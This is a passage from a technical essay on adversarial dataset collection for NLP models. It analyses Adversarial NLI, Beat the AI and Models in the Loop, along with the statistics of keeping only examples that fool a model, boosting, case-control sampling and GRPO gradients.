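The same bias affects the more favourable experiment, in which adversarial examples replaced some of the ordinary ones. Before the swap, RoBERTa scored 26.1% on round two and 27.1% on round three, which is worse than chance. About two fifths of its gain on each round only brought it up to chance. A model could make that much progress by losing the habits that writers had exploited, without learning to answer the questions.

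The scores after the swap, 42.9% and 42.0%, are also close to what a model can get without seeing the passage. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on Adversarial NLI and showed it only the hypotheses, it scored 42.6% on round two and 41.5% on round three. The two models may have given different answers, but the scores provide little evidence that the swap made RoBERTa better at comparing a hypothesis with a passage in these rounds. Nie and colleagues noticed a similar match in their main results and thought the tests were too hard for the models of the time.

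Round one gives better evidence. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 72.6% in that round, while a version given only the hypotheses reached 51.0%. The writers had been trying to fool BERT, so RoBERTa did not start at a special disadvantage. RoBERTa must have used the passage to score so well, and the adversarial examples evidently helped it use the passage.

Failed attempts to fool the model seem to be useful training data for ordinary tests. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the 163,000 Adversarial NLI examples alone, and it scored 83.5% on SNLI and about 86% on MultiNLI. BERT did about as well on MultiNLI after training on 943,000 examples from SNLI and MultiNLI themselves. This isn't a fair comparison of the datasets, because RoBERTa is a better model than BERT and reached almost 91% with the larger training set. Still, only about 10,000 of the adversarial examples were verified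 successes. Those may have been enough to teach RoBERTa the task, but it seems more likely that much of what it learned came from the failures.

If so, models trained on unverified examples may have learned something from them despite scoring at chance. Failed attempts could teach a model the patterns that hold in most ordinary text, while the Adversarial NLI tests contain only cases where such patterns had misled a model. Nie and colleagues could have checked this by testing the models from their equal-size comparison on SNLI and MultiNLI, but they described its results only for the adversarial rounds.

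How a team mixes the training data also affects how much accuracy the model loses on ordinary examples. In the swap, RoBERTa kept training on ordinary examples alongside the adversarial ones, and its ordinary scores held up. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, a model already trained on the task was trained further on round one. Its accuracy on round one rose from 21% to 44%, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 82% on SNLI and from 86% to 77% on MultiNLI. One likely reason is that the extra training included no ordinary examples. Most of the round-one training examples were failed attempts to fool the model, so including failures does not by itself prevent such losses.

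### Twenty rounds and a neutral test

Wallace and colleagues avoided the problem of choosing test examples because a model got them wrong. Eight researchers wrote the examples without a model to fool. Fifteen crowdworkers then labelled each example, and the team removed 21 on which nine or fewer had chosen the intended label. If training on adversarial data improves scores on this test, the reason can't be that the training and test examples were chosen to fool the same model.

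The model trained on standard data scored higher until each group had written about 220 hypotheses per passage. After 20 rounds, the model trained on examples written against the regularly updated opponent scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the standard model, which must therefore have scored about 79%. Individual crowdworkers averaged 93.2%, so adversarial collection closed a little more than a third of the gap between the standard model and people.

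The adversarial groups achieved this with fewer examples. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, but verifiers disagreed more often about the adversarial ones. That left 7,684 standard examples, 7,102 written against the fixed model and 6,911 written against the updated one. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues judged them better value in the long run because more standard examples had almost stopped helping.

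The differences between the final models were statistically significant, and the ranking was the same on a validation set that pooled examples from all three groups. But the significance tests only account for chance in the models' results on this set of test examples. Each method had a single group of 104 to 121 writers, and another group might have written better or worse examples.

Differences in the hypotheses may explain why the adversarial data eventually did better. A model that saw only the hypothesis predicted the label correctly 75.4% of the time in the standard data, compared with 69.3% in the data from the fixed opponent and 69.7% in the data from the updated one. Copying was also a less reliable clue. Among hypotheses that repeated nearly all their words from the passage, 54.2% were entailed in the standard data, compared with 47.3% in the data from the updated opponent. Adversarial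 hypotheses were also longer and harder to read, and those written against the updated opponent became more complex over the rounds.

Wallace and colleagues thought that such varied and difficult examples might be hard to learn from in small numbers and more useful in large ones. That would explain why standard data gave better results at first.

### Did the gains carry over to other models and texts?

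To test whether adversarial data helps only the kind of model the writers were trying to fool, Wallace and colleagues trained a different language model, ALBERT, on the three datasets. Before training on any of the new examples, it scored 69.1% on the expert test. It reached 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with data from the fixed opponent and 85.8% with data from the updated one.

The ranking for ALBERT was the same as for RoBERTa, but the advantage was smaller. With data from the updated opponent, ALBERT made about 16% fewer errors than with standard data, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa. Some of RoBERTa's gain may therefore have come from training on examples that targeted its own weaknesses. The rest carried over to a model that no writer had tried to fool, which is a stronger sign that the examples were better.

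The gains did not carry over to other texts. The team tested the final RoBERTa models on part of MultiNLI and on HANS, a set of examples designed to catch models that infer entailment from shared words. All three did about as well as the original RoBERTa, which had trained on none of the new data, so the standard examples hadn't helped either. This is weak evidence against adversarial data, because around 7,000 hypotheses of any kind about ten passages may be too few to change a model's performance on other texts. Still, the result has no support beyond those ten passages.

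### Process without a test of success

Both adversarial datasets included examples that failed to fool the model as well as examples that succeeded, and both eventually outperformed standard data. This supports the idea that the adversarial process improves what people write. As in the question-answering study, the bonus for fooling the model could explain part of the effect.

The results also hint that the value of a dataset depended on more than how many successes it contained. Writers fooled the fixed model at a fairly constant rate, but they fooled the updated model less often as it improved. Both groups started against the same model, so the data collected against the updated model probably contained fewer successes, yet the models trained on it performed best.

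The successes could still account for most of the benefit. An example that fools an improved model may be more useful for training than one that fools the original, so fewer successes could have produced a larger gain. Wallace and colleagues recorded whether each example had fooled the model it was written against, but did not report results from training on the successes and failures separately. Even if their verified failures were as valuable as their successes, the same might not be true of the unchecked failures that make up most of Adversarial NLI.

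## What does keeping only the successes do to a dataset?

Even if trying to fool a model had no effect on what people wrote, keeping only the successes would still change the dataset. Every label would contradict the model's answer, a larger share of labels would be wrong, and some kinds of example would almost disappear. These effects may help explain why models trained only on successes did poorly in the question-answering study. Statisticians and machine-learning theorists dealt with similar problems long before adversarial data collection, and two of their solutions show what a success-only dataset lacks.

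### Every label contradicts the old model

A team could select difficult examples by their text alone, perhaps by keeping the longest sentences. This would change how often each kind of sentence appeared, but not how people labelled it. If the team instead keeps the examples a model gets wrong, whether an example stays depends partly on its label.

Suppose 100 people write almost the same borderline sentence in a task with two labels, A and B. Ninety of them label it A and ten B, and the model in the loop predicts A. The success-only set keeps only the ten copies labelled B. A model trained on it learns to label the sentence B, although 90% of people would choose A.

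Bayes' rule gives the general relationship:

odds of A among kept copies = odds of A among all copies × (chance of keeping an A ÷ chance of keeping a B)

Here the odds of A start at 9 to 1, but the chance of keeping an A is zero, so the odds among kept copies are zero. If only 60 people had chosen A, the odds would have started at 1.5 to 1 and still ended at zero. The kept labels therefore can't show whether people were nearly unanimous or almost evenly split.

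Verification would remove most of the ten copies, because most checkers would choose A. Under the rule Nie and colleagues used, with two checkers and a third to break ties, a copy labelled B would pass only 2.8% of the time. The dataset would then contain few, if any, copies of this sentence, and any that remained would still have the minority label.

Verification doesn't help when similar sentences really have different labels. In the earlier example, the ten successful hypotheses containing "never" would all pass verification, and a model trained on them could still learn the reverse of the usual pattern.

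A success-only set contains only examples that the old model got wrong. In a two-label task, a new model that could reproduce the old one's answers would therefore score 100% on this set by always giving the opposite answer. If the old model had been right on 80% of all attempts, the same strategy would be right on only 20% of them. MIT's *Boosting notes* explain that a classifier that is wrong more than half the time can be made useful by flipping its answers, but one that is wrong exactly half the time is useless.

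A new neural network can't look up the old model's answers during training. But if both start from the same pretrained model, the new one may rely on similar clues and learn to reverse them. It will probably also learn some genuine skills, so reversing all of the old model's answers is a worst case.

The problem is less severe when there are more possible answers. Ruling out the old model's answer leaves only two options in a task with three labels, but it may leave dozens of phrases in question answering. Inversion therefore probably explains little of why success-only training did poorly in the question-answering study, although a weaker version is possible. If the old model usually took its answer from the sentence that shared the most words with the question, the correct answers in a success-only set would often be elsewhere, and a new model might learn to avoid that sentence.

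### Wrong labels collect among the successes

Mislabelled examples often look like successes because the model disagrees with the wrong label, so keeping only the successes also keeps many of the mistakes. Suppose writers make 1,000 attempts and mislabel 5% of them, and the model errs on 10% of the correctly labelled examples and disagrees with 90% of the wrong labels. The apparent successes would then include 95 correctly labelled examples and 45 mislabelled ones, so about 32% of the kept examples would have wrong labels.

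Of the 950 examples with correct labels, the model gets 95 wrong. Of the 50 with wrong labels, it disagrees with the label on 45. The software therefore records 140 successes, of which 45 are mislabelled. The last row of the table shows what happens if checkers then reject 90% of the wrong labels and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones.

| Group | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
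| Failed attempts | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Apparent successes | 95 | 45 | 32.1% |
| Successes after verification | about 90 | about 4.5 | 4.7% |

Keeping only the successes raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 32%, even though nobody made more mistakes. Verifying the successes lowers it to about 5%, still eight times the share among the unchecked failures. Checking only the 140 apparent successes and keeping all the failures would produce a combined set with about 1% wrong labels.

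The problem gets worse as models improve, because a better model makes fewer real errors while the number of labelling mistakes depends on the writers. If the model got only 2% of the correctly labelled examples wrong, there would be 19 real successes and the same 45 false ones, so 70% of the apparent successes would be mislabelled. After verification, about 20% would still be mislabelled.

These numbers are invented, but in Adversarial NLI, too, many apparent successes failed verification.

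The calculation also assumes that the model usually disagrees with a wrong label. If a misleading phrase confuses both the writer and the model, they may give the example the same wrong label, and it will count as a failure. The share of wrong labels among failures could then be well above 0.6%. But a bonus for fooling the model gives writers a reason to submit doubtful labels, which would add false successes.

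*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025), a theoretical study of how to choose training data, includes a rule that keeps an example only if it passes a difficulty test and an oracle, or perfect judge, confirms its label. A verified success nearly meets both conditions, but human checkers make mistakes, and they will be least reliable on the difficult examples that a team collecting successes wants most.

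### An exam made from model failures

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, used this kind of selection to build a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, rejecting those that existing models answered correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models and went to expert reviewers. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse than chance on average, so someone who knew the models' answers could improve their own score by avoiding them. The exam is for testing models, not training them, but the same selection can let errors into a training set.

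Many errors survived the expert review. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They judged 668 sound as published, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the explanation that accompanied the answer, so not all of the 1,143 repaired questions had wrong answers.

The audit found that errors in the questions and answers had made models look much worse than they were. GPT-5.2 scored 33.4% on all the original text-only questions, but only 14.4% on those whose question or answer the auditors later corrected. After the corrections, it scored 52.5% on that group, and other models gained about 30 to 40 points. The errors also made models look more overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the corrected questions.

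Some of the improvement may come from the audit itself. Zhai and colleagues ran several models eight times on each question and showed the results to their experts, which may have drawn the experts towards the models' answers. The audit also covered only questions that had passed the filter. Without the error rate among the rejected questions, the audit cannot show how much of the problem came from selecting on model failure and how much from writing very difficult questions.

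A smaller review also found wrong answers, though less often. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close check of 99 multi-step physics questions from the exam. In 16, the reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about metal fatigue requires assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard.

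That question resembles the borderline sentence with labels A and B. When experts could defend two answers, the filter let the question through only if the models' answers differed from its author's. If the author and the models happened to make the same assumption, the question never reached the reviewers.

### What the model already handled disappears

Keeping only the successes also changes the mix of topics and skills, even if every label is correct. Suppose people try to fool the model with 800 questions about simple facts and 200 that require arithmetic. The model gets 2.5% of the factual questions wrong and 40% of the arithmetic ones. The success-only set then contains 20 factual questions and 80 arithmetic ones, so the share of arithmetic questions rises from 20% to 80%. If the model had answered every factual question correctly, the set would contain only arithmetic questions.

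*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues that building a test only from a model's errors can "systematically eliminate coverage" of skills that the task requires but the model has already mastered. This selection is "mode-seeking", meaning it concentrates on a few areas where errors are common and leaves much of the task uncovered, which makes the dataset less diverse.

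This shift can be useful for training if the team wants to fix the old model's weaknesses. But if the new model starts from a general language model and has no other training on the task, it may also need training on questions about simple facts. The old model could already answer those questions, but the new one has to learn to do so from its own training data.

The selected examples also change as the model in the loop gets better. Phang and colleagues found that filtering ordinary test sets with stronger models left harder subsets. A team that uses a very strong model may therefore get a dataset that is harder, less varied and, by the earlier calculation, more likely to contain wrong labels.

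### Schapire's half-and-half mixture

Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, asked whether a learning method that does only slightly better than guessing could become one that is almost always right. The proof that it could relied on a procedure known as boosting by filtering, which selects examples partly by a model's errors but does not keep only the errors. It trains three classifiers, which might be called the starter, the corrector and the tie-breaker:

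1. Train the starter on ordinary examples.
2. Flip a fair coin to choose each training example for the corrector. On heads, draw ordinary examples until the starter gets one right, and keep that one. On tails, draw until the starter gets one wrong, and keep that one.
3. Train the tie-breaker on ordinary examples about which the starter and the corrector disagree.
4. For each new example, take the majority vote of the three.

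Suppose each of the three classifiers has an error rate of at most *a* on the kind of data it trained on, where *a* is below one half. Schapire proved that the vote's error rate on ordinary examples is then at most 3*a*² − 2*a*³. If *a* is 30%, that limit is 21.6%. Repeating the procedure, with each vote treated as a single classifier, lowers the limit to about 12%, and further repetitions can make it as small as desired.

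The coin is used to "destroy this advantage" that the starter has over guessing. Without it, the corrector would train only on the starter's mistakes, and in a two-label task it could score perfectly on them by giving the opposite of the starter's answer. The two would then disagree about every ordinary example, so the tie-breaker would train on ordinary examples, just as the starter did, and would decide every vote. Its error rate could be as high as *a*, so the procedure might not reduce error at all.

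With the coin, the starter's answer is correct for about half of the corrector's training examples, and the opposite answer is correct for the rest. The corrector can do better than 50% only by learning something that the starter's answers don't reveal.

Teams that add successes to an existing dataset create a rough version of this mixture. Suppose the old model correctly labels 9,000 of 10,000 ordinary examples, and a team adds 5,000 successes. The old model now correctly labels 9,000 of 15,000, or 60%, so always giving the opposite of its answer would score only 40%. The team would have to add more than 8,000 successes before the opposite answers scored above 50%.

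In *Improving Performance in Neural Networks Using a Boosting Algorithm*, Drucker, Schapire and Simard tried the procedure on images of handwritten digits from American postal codes. They had only 9,709 training images, too few to supply enough errors, so they made slightly distorted copies. They passed 153,000 copies through the starter to collect 9,709 for the corrector. The starter had misclassified about half of those 9,709.

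The starter had a test error rate of 4.9%, the corrector 5.8% and the tie-breaker 16.9%, so both networks trained on selected images did worse than the one trained on ordinary images. But a vote among the three had an error rate of 4.0%, and adding their outputs together reduced it to 3.6%. The selected images helped because the networks trained on them made different mistakes from the starter. In adversarial data collection, a team usually trains one new model and uses it alone, so the team doesn't get this benefit from the old model's strengths.

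Mixing equal numbers of questions that the old model got right and wrong also removes its advantage only on average. Suppose the old model errs on 10% of the 800 factual and 200 arithmetic questions combined. In the equal mixture, it would be right on about 81% of the factual questions but only 14% of the arithmetic ones. If the task has two labels, a new model could still do well by copying the old model's answers on factual questions and reversing them on arithmetic ones.

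### Oversample the surprises, then correct for it

In *Local case-control sampling*, Fithian and Hastie (2013) developed a method that balances the labels separately for each kind of input. They wanted to save computing time on very large datasets in which most labels are easy to predict, as in spam filtering. Their method is for logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature of an input by a coefficient and adds up the results to get the logarithm of the odds of a label.

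The method starts with a pilot, an earlier model that gives a reasonable estimate of each label's probability. If *y* is 1 for label A and 0 for label B, and *p* is the pilot's probability of A, the method keeps an example with probability |*y* − *p*|. An example has a 1% chance of being kept if the pilot gave its label a probability of 99%, and a 99% chance if the pilot gave its label a probability of 1%.

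Suppose the pilot gives A a probability of 90% for the borderline sentence that 90 people labelled A and 10 labelled B. The method keeps 10% of the A copies and 90% of the B copies, which on average leaves nine of each. Each remaining label is equally likely to be A or B, so the pilot's answer no longer helps to predict it.

A model trained on this sample would wrongly assign A and B equal probability. The method corrects this by multiplying the model's odds by the pilot's odds of 9 to 1, which recovers the original 90%. In logistic regression, this is the same as adding the pilot's coefficients to the new model's.

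The correction can also fix an error in the pilot's prediction. Suppose 80 people had chosen A and 20 had chosen B, but the pilot still gave A 90%. The sample would contain eight A copies and 18 B copies on average. Multiplying the odds of 8 to 18 by nine gives 4 to 1, or 80%, which is A's true share.

Success-only selection uses the same rule as local case-control sampling, but with a pilot model whose predicted probability *p* is always 0 or 1. The probability of keeping an example, |*y* − *p*|, is then 1 when the pilot is wrong and 0 when it is right. Local case-control sampling works because every example has some chance of being kept. Without that, the selection can't be corrected for, because the correction would have to multiply odds of zero by infinity.

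The final estimate has exactly twice the variance it would have had with all the data, even when the sample is a tiny part of the whole. This assumes that the logistic model has the right form, and that the pilot is independent of the data and approaches the right answer as its own data grow. Making each example up to five times as likely to be kept, with weights to correct for those whose chance is capped at 100%, cuts the extra variance from 100% to 20% but makes the sample about three times as large.

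Fithian and Hastie also give an invented example of how a cruder correction can fail. Eating oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. If researchers fit a logistic model without this interaction to the full data, they estimate that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about four. If they instead sample equal numbers of sick and healthy people, fit the same model and make the standard adjustment for the sampling, they estimate that oatmeal cuts the odds by more than half. The sampling gives more weight to people without a family history, and the adjustment doesn't undo that.

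### How much of this applies to neural networks?

The argument for mixing examples the old model got right with ones it got wrong applies to any kind of model. If the old model is right on half of a two-label training set, no learner can do better than 50% just by copying or reversing its answers. With three equally common labels, copying would be no better than guessing only if the old model were right on a third of the examples and its errors were spread evenly over the other two labels. In a half-and-half mixture, copying would still be right 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

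The rule for correcting the odds also applies to any classifier that estimates probabilities. With neural networks, a team could add the pilot's log-odds to the new network's output, since adding the two networks' coefficients would generally produce nonsense. The variance guarantee doesn't extend to these other classifiers, because its proof depends on logistic regression.

The proof also assumes that no straight boundary separates the labels perfectly. Large neural networks can often fit every label in their training data. When they do, further training can push their estimated odds towards infinity, and a finite correction then makes little difference.

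Overconfidence is another obstacle. Suppose the pilot is a neural network that gives A a probability of 99.9% for the sentence that 90 people labelled A and ten labelled B. Each A copy would have a 0.1% chance of being kept, and more than 90% of the time none would survive. In those cases the sample would be the same as a success-only set, apart from the occasional loss of a B copy.

Schapire's proof assumes that each input has one true label. Borderline sentences and labelling mistakes both break this assumption. With the error rates from the earlier calculation, about 16% of the labels in an unverified half-and-half mixture would be wrong, compared with 5% of all attempts. Local case-control sampling handles these errors better because its correction restores the original proportions of labels, including the wrong ones, but it does not identify which labels are wrong.

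The proof also requires a learner that can beat guessing on any selection of examples, and an endless supply of examples to select from. Neural networks may not meet the first requirement when the selected examples are few and difficult. *Boosting and Other Ensemble Methods* compared methods on images of characters and found that a single network did best with small training sets and boosting did best with large ones. The second requirement is harder to meet when people have to write every example. Drucker and colleagues could make thousands of distorted copies of an image with little effort, but a writer who fools a model once in ten tries must write ten examples for each success.

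Both methods also assume that the source of the examples doesn't react to the model, but writers do. Even a perfect correction would therefore recover only the mix of examples people write while trying to fool a model, which may differ greatly from the mix the new model will receive in use.

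## Why can an example the model got right still teach something?

Failed attempts to fool a model could still be useful for training. A model can choose the right answer with low confidence. A different model, or a retrained copy of the same one, might get the example wrong. And people may write more useful examples when they are trying to fool a model, even if they don't succeed.

### A right answer can leave room for improvement

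Whether an attempt succeeds depends only on which answer the model prefers, but training depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct answer. In a task with two labels, a model typically computes a score *s* for the correct label and converts it to a probability *p*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The usual measure of error in training, logistic loss, is −ln *p*. It would reach zero only if *p* were exactly 1, so even a right answer leaves some loss to reduce. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the score *s*. Since *p* rises with *s* at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), the gradient is −(1/*p*) × *p*(1 − *p*), or −(1 − *p*). Training therefore pushes each example's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*.

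If the model gives the correct label a probability of 40%, it chooses the other label, so the attempt to fool it succeeds and the push is 0.6. At 70% the attempt fails, but the push is still 0.3, half as strong. At 99% the attempt also fails, and the push is only 0.01, one-thirtieth of the push from the near miss at 70%.

The same formula applies with three labels. In the lighthouse example, the model gave "contradiction" 97% for the first hypothesis and 81% for the second, so the pushes are 0.03 and 0.19. For the third, it gave "neutral" the highest probability, so "contradiction" had at most 50% and the push is at least 0.5.

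Failed attempts to fool the model are common, so their smaller pushes on the model during training can add up. Suppose 100 attempts include 10 successes, where the model gives the correct answer a probability of 40%, 30 near misses at 70% and 60 easy examples at 99%. If each example's push is one minus that probability, the successes contribute a total of 6, the near misses 9 and the easy examples 0.6. The failures supply more than 60% of the total push, almost all of it from near misses.

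Question answering has another kind of near miss, such as when the model answers "New York City" and the reference answer is "New York". The attempt to fool the model counts as a failure, but models like BERT predict the start and end of an answer separately, so the model could still learn a lot from this example about where an answer should end.

The size of a push doesn't measure how useful an example is. Pushes from different examples can cancel out, and a mislabeled example can produce a large one. If the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99, which is larger than the push from the genuine success at 40%. The published comparisons of training sets also sort attempts only by whether the model was right, ignoring how confident it was. The formula is certain, but we can only guess how much near misses contribute in real datasets.

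An example's influence also depends on which model the team is training. The probabilities above are those of the model in the loop. A new model that has not yet learned a two-label task gives each label about 50%, so successful and failed attempts to fool the model in the loop influence the new model about equally at first. Easy examples lose their influence only as the new model learns to handle them. If the team instead continues to train the model in the loop, the easy failures have almost no influence from the start.

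### Some reinforcement learning does ignore solved problems

In one common way of training language models, a problem that the model always solves really does have no effect. The method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, a checker gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and training encourages answers that did better than the group's average:

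advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If seven of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 0.4 and the wrong one about −2.6. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the prompt produces no gradient.

*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability that a group's answers are all right or all wrong as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where *p* is the chance that the model solves the prompt on one try and *G* is the number of tries. With eight tries, a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time has no effect in 92% of groups, while one it solves 70% of the time has no effect in 6%. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026), only about 34% of groups contained both right and wrong answers early in the training of a small model, and 44% to 49% did for two larger ones. In most of the small model's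 remaining groups, every answer was wrong, while larger models had more groups in which every answer was right.

Researchers therefore often filter these prompts out. *ReNCE* (2026) describes a stricter filter that keeps only prompts on which at least half of the model's answers are wrong. This worked better than removing only prompts with identical rewards. The filter is based on the current model's answers, and most prompts are reconsidered as that model changes. A success-only adversarial dataset, however, permanently leaves out failed attempts to fool the model because of an older model's answers, so the result doesn't clearly support collecting data that way.

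The gradient is also missing because of the comparison within a group, not because of the prompt. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists methods that avoid this problem, including one that uses the model's uncertainty about each word to learn from groups with identical rewards. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), a statistical adjustment that restored some gradient to these groups improved the results. It applied to all-wrong groups as well as all-right ones, so the improvement may not have come from the solved prompts. Ordinary supervised training doesn't need this adjustment because it compares the model's prediction with a known answer.

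### A retrained copy might get the example wrong

*Beat the AI* shows how much a writer's success can depend on which copy of a model they face. Bartolo and colleagues trained BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD. The models gave exactly the reference answer to 65.5%, 82.7% and 86.9% of validation questions, respectively. The researchers then used each model to collect a separate dataset of 10,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test questions, all of which had beaten that model. Writers earned $2 per task, writing up to five such questions in each.

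The team also retrained each model ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. By design, the original models had given none of the reference answers in their own validation sets. On average, the retrained copies of BiDAF gave 10.7% of them, those of BERT 19.7% and those of RoBERTa 15.7%. So about a fifth of the questions that beat BERT would have failed to beat another copy of it. The true share is probably higher, because a partly right answer could also count as a win for the model.

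If chance in training turns some successes into failures, it should also turn some failures into successes. Bartolo and colleagues didn't keep the failures, so we can't check this directly, but we can make a rough estimate from their numbers. Writers fooled BERT on 47.1% of attempts, so about nine of the 47 successes in every 100 attempts would have failed against a new copy. If that copy made as many mistakes overall, about nine of the 53 failures, or one in six, would have fooled it. The real number is probably lower, since the writers were looking for the original copy's mistakes and a new copy should make fewer of them.

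Whether a question fools a model should vary even more between models of different types, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Kaushik and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model trained on the same 23,100 pairs as the models in the loop. It gave exactly the reference answer to 49.2% of the questions that had fooled ELECTRA but only 7.3% of those that had fooled BERT. Its scores on the matching standard questions, which nobody had written to fool a model, also differed greatly, at 64.5% and 32.7%, so much of the gap must come from some other difference between the two test sets.

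### Questions that beat a weak model also taught a strong one

Bartolo and colleagues next asked whether questions that beat a weak model help train a stronger one. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores after training on 10,000 questions from each source. The SQuAD training questions came from the same passages as the adversarial ones. For DROP and Natural Questions, the team used only questions whose answer is a single stretch of the passage.

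| Training questions | Test: beat RoBERTa | Test: beat BERT | SQuAD | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (SQuAD) | 22.1 | 34.0 | 82.8 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Beat BiDAF | 39.9 | 51.5 | 80.0 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Beat BERT | 38.8 | 49.8 | 75.1 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Beat RoBERTa | 41.0 | 49.5 | 72.1 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

When tested on questions that had fooled RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BiDAF improved 94% as much as one trained on questions that had fooled RoBERTa. On the other four tests, training on the BiDAF questions worked better.

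After training on all of SQuAD, RoBERTa gave the exact reference answer to 48.9% of the test questions that had fooled BiDAF. If the training questions were similar, about half of them would have been failed attempts against RoBERTa. Yet training on them apparently did nearly as much to correct RoBERTa's weaknesses as training on questions that had all fooled it.

The evidence is indirect, however, because every question in the BiDAF set had fooled some model, and none was written in a failed attempt to fool RoBERTa. In samples of 100 questions from each set, 11% of the BiDAF questions required a comparison, against 3% of the RoBERTa questions. This difference may explain the higher DROP score. The RoBERTa set may also contain more wrong answers. When other people tried to answer the validation and test questions, at least one of three matched the reference answer for 88% of the BiDAF questions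 and 83% of the RoBERTa ones. The team removed the questions that nobody matched from the validation and test sets, but did not check the training questions in the same way.

Adding all of SQuAD to the training data changed the order. On the questions that had beaten RoBERTa, the model scored 26.7 when trained on SQuAD alone, 42.4 with the BiDAF questions added, and 45.9 with the RoBERTa questions added instead. The three scores on SQuAD itself were within half a point of each other. So questions that beat the stronger model do seem to teach RoBERTa something extra once it has enough ordinary examples, but the BiDAF questions still produced about four fifths of the gain that the RoBERTa questions did.

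BiDAF learned very little from questions it had answered wrong. After training on 10,000 of them, it had an F1 score of 11.6 on similar test questions and 20.9 on SQuAD, compared with 15.7 and 54.3 after training on SQuAD questions. An error shows that a model lacks some skill, but the model may be unable to learn that skill from the examples it gets wrong.

### What happens when almost every attempt fails?

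The best evidence that failed attempts are useful comes from an experiment in which people hardly ever succeeded. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions under 20 conditions. In 16 of these, the writers tried to fool an ELECTRA model that was then the best question-answering model on Dynabench. It had been trained on SQuAD, the *Beat the AI* questions and machine-written questions. Writers earned a bonus for each valid question the model got wrong. Three other people checked each question, and the team collected 2,000 valid training questions per condition, whether or not they had fooled the model.

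The simplest comparison is between two groups who wrote questions without assistance, one with a model to fool and one without. The first group fooled the model on only 1.86% of their questions, so about 37 of the 2,000 questions in their training set were successes. Yet a new ELECTRA model trained on that set averaged 58.8 F1 on the MRQA tests, much better than the 52.0 for one trained on the second group's standard questions. It scored higher on all twelve datasets, although two of them, SearchQA and DROP, accounted for more than 40% of the total gain. It also scored 26.9 against 21.1 on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa. Standard data was slightly better only on the main SQuAD test, by 0.7 points.

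In principle, the 37 successes could have produced the whole improvement, and the team did not train a model without them. Other conditions make that unlikely. In these, a program suggested questions that people could accept, edit or reject. It started with the questions to which it assigned the highest probability, those on which the ELECTRA opponent had done worst, or those about which ELECTRA was least certain. The team tried each ordering with and without an opponent for the writers to fool. Writers without an opponent never saw ELECTRA's answers, but the table still shows how often their questions would have fooled it.

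| Suggestions offered first | Fooling rate, no opponent | Fooling rate, opponent | MRQA F1, no opponent | MRQA F1, opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0.63% | 1.86% | 52.0 | 58.8 |
| Most likely | 0.62% | 2.25% | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| ELECTRA did worst | 4.02% | 4.66% | 54.3 | 55.0 |
| ELECTRA least certain | 2.77% | 2.41% | 53.2 | 58.4 |

Having an opponent improved the MRQA score in all four comparisons. In the last row, it raised the score by 5.2 points even though the resulting questions fooled ELECTRA slightly less often. People who had no opponent but started from the suggestions on which ELECTRA had done worst produced more than twice as many questions that fooled it as the unassisted adversarial writers did. The questions from the group without an opponent were still much less useful for training.

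Across the 16 conditions with an opponent, higher fooling rates tended to go with lower MRQA scores, although the team had treated a higher fooling rate as a sign of better training data. The unassisted writers had the lowest fooling rate and the highest MRQA score. The suggestions given to the other writers may partly explain this pattern, because they could have made the questions more alike. Some assisted conditions did better on the hardest *Beat the AI* questions, with scores of up to 30.7, but the program that suggested their questions had learned to write them from that same collection.

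Each condition produced only one dataset, and the published scores don't include the variation between training runs. The four comparisons in the table at least agree in direction, and each involved different groups of writers.

It is also unclear why adversarial data did better than standard data in *Models in the Loop* but worse on most non-adversarial tests in the study by Kaushik and colleagues. *Models in the Loop* used far smaller training sets and suggested that adversarial data helps most when examples are scarce, probably because it is more varied. But in the 20-round NLI experiment, standard data had the advantage early on and adversarial data overtook it later. Better checking could also matter, since *Models in the Loop* verified every question and Kaushik and colleagues verified about a fifth. When *Models in the Loop* added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each unassisted set, the adversarial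 advantage on MRQA shrank from 6.8 points to 4.0.

The new model had also seen far less training data than the opponent. On the three *Beat the AI* tests, the opponent had F1 scores of 77.6, 71.5 and 63.2, while the new model trained on the unassisted adversarial set had 53.0, 34.2 and 26.9. Many questions that were easy for the opponent were probably hard for the new model. The experiment supports training a new model on failed attempts, but it doesn't show that they would have improved the opponent.

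### Is it the feedback, the instructions or the pay?

In both randomised question-answering studies, feedback, instructions and pay changed together. Repeated attempts on the same passage can't explain the differences between groups, because everyone wrote five questions per passage.

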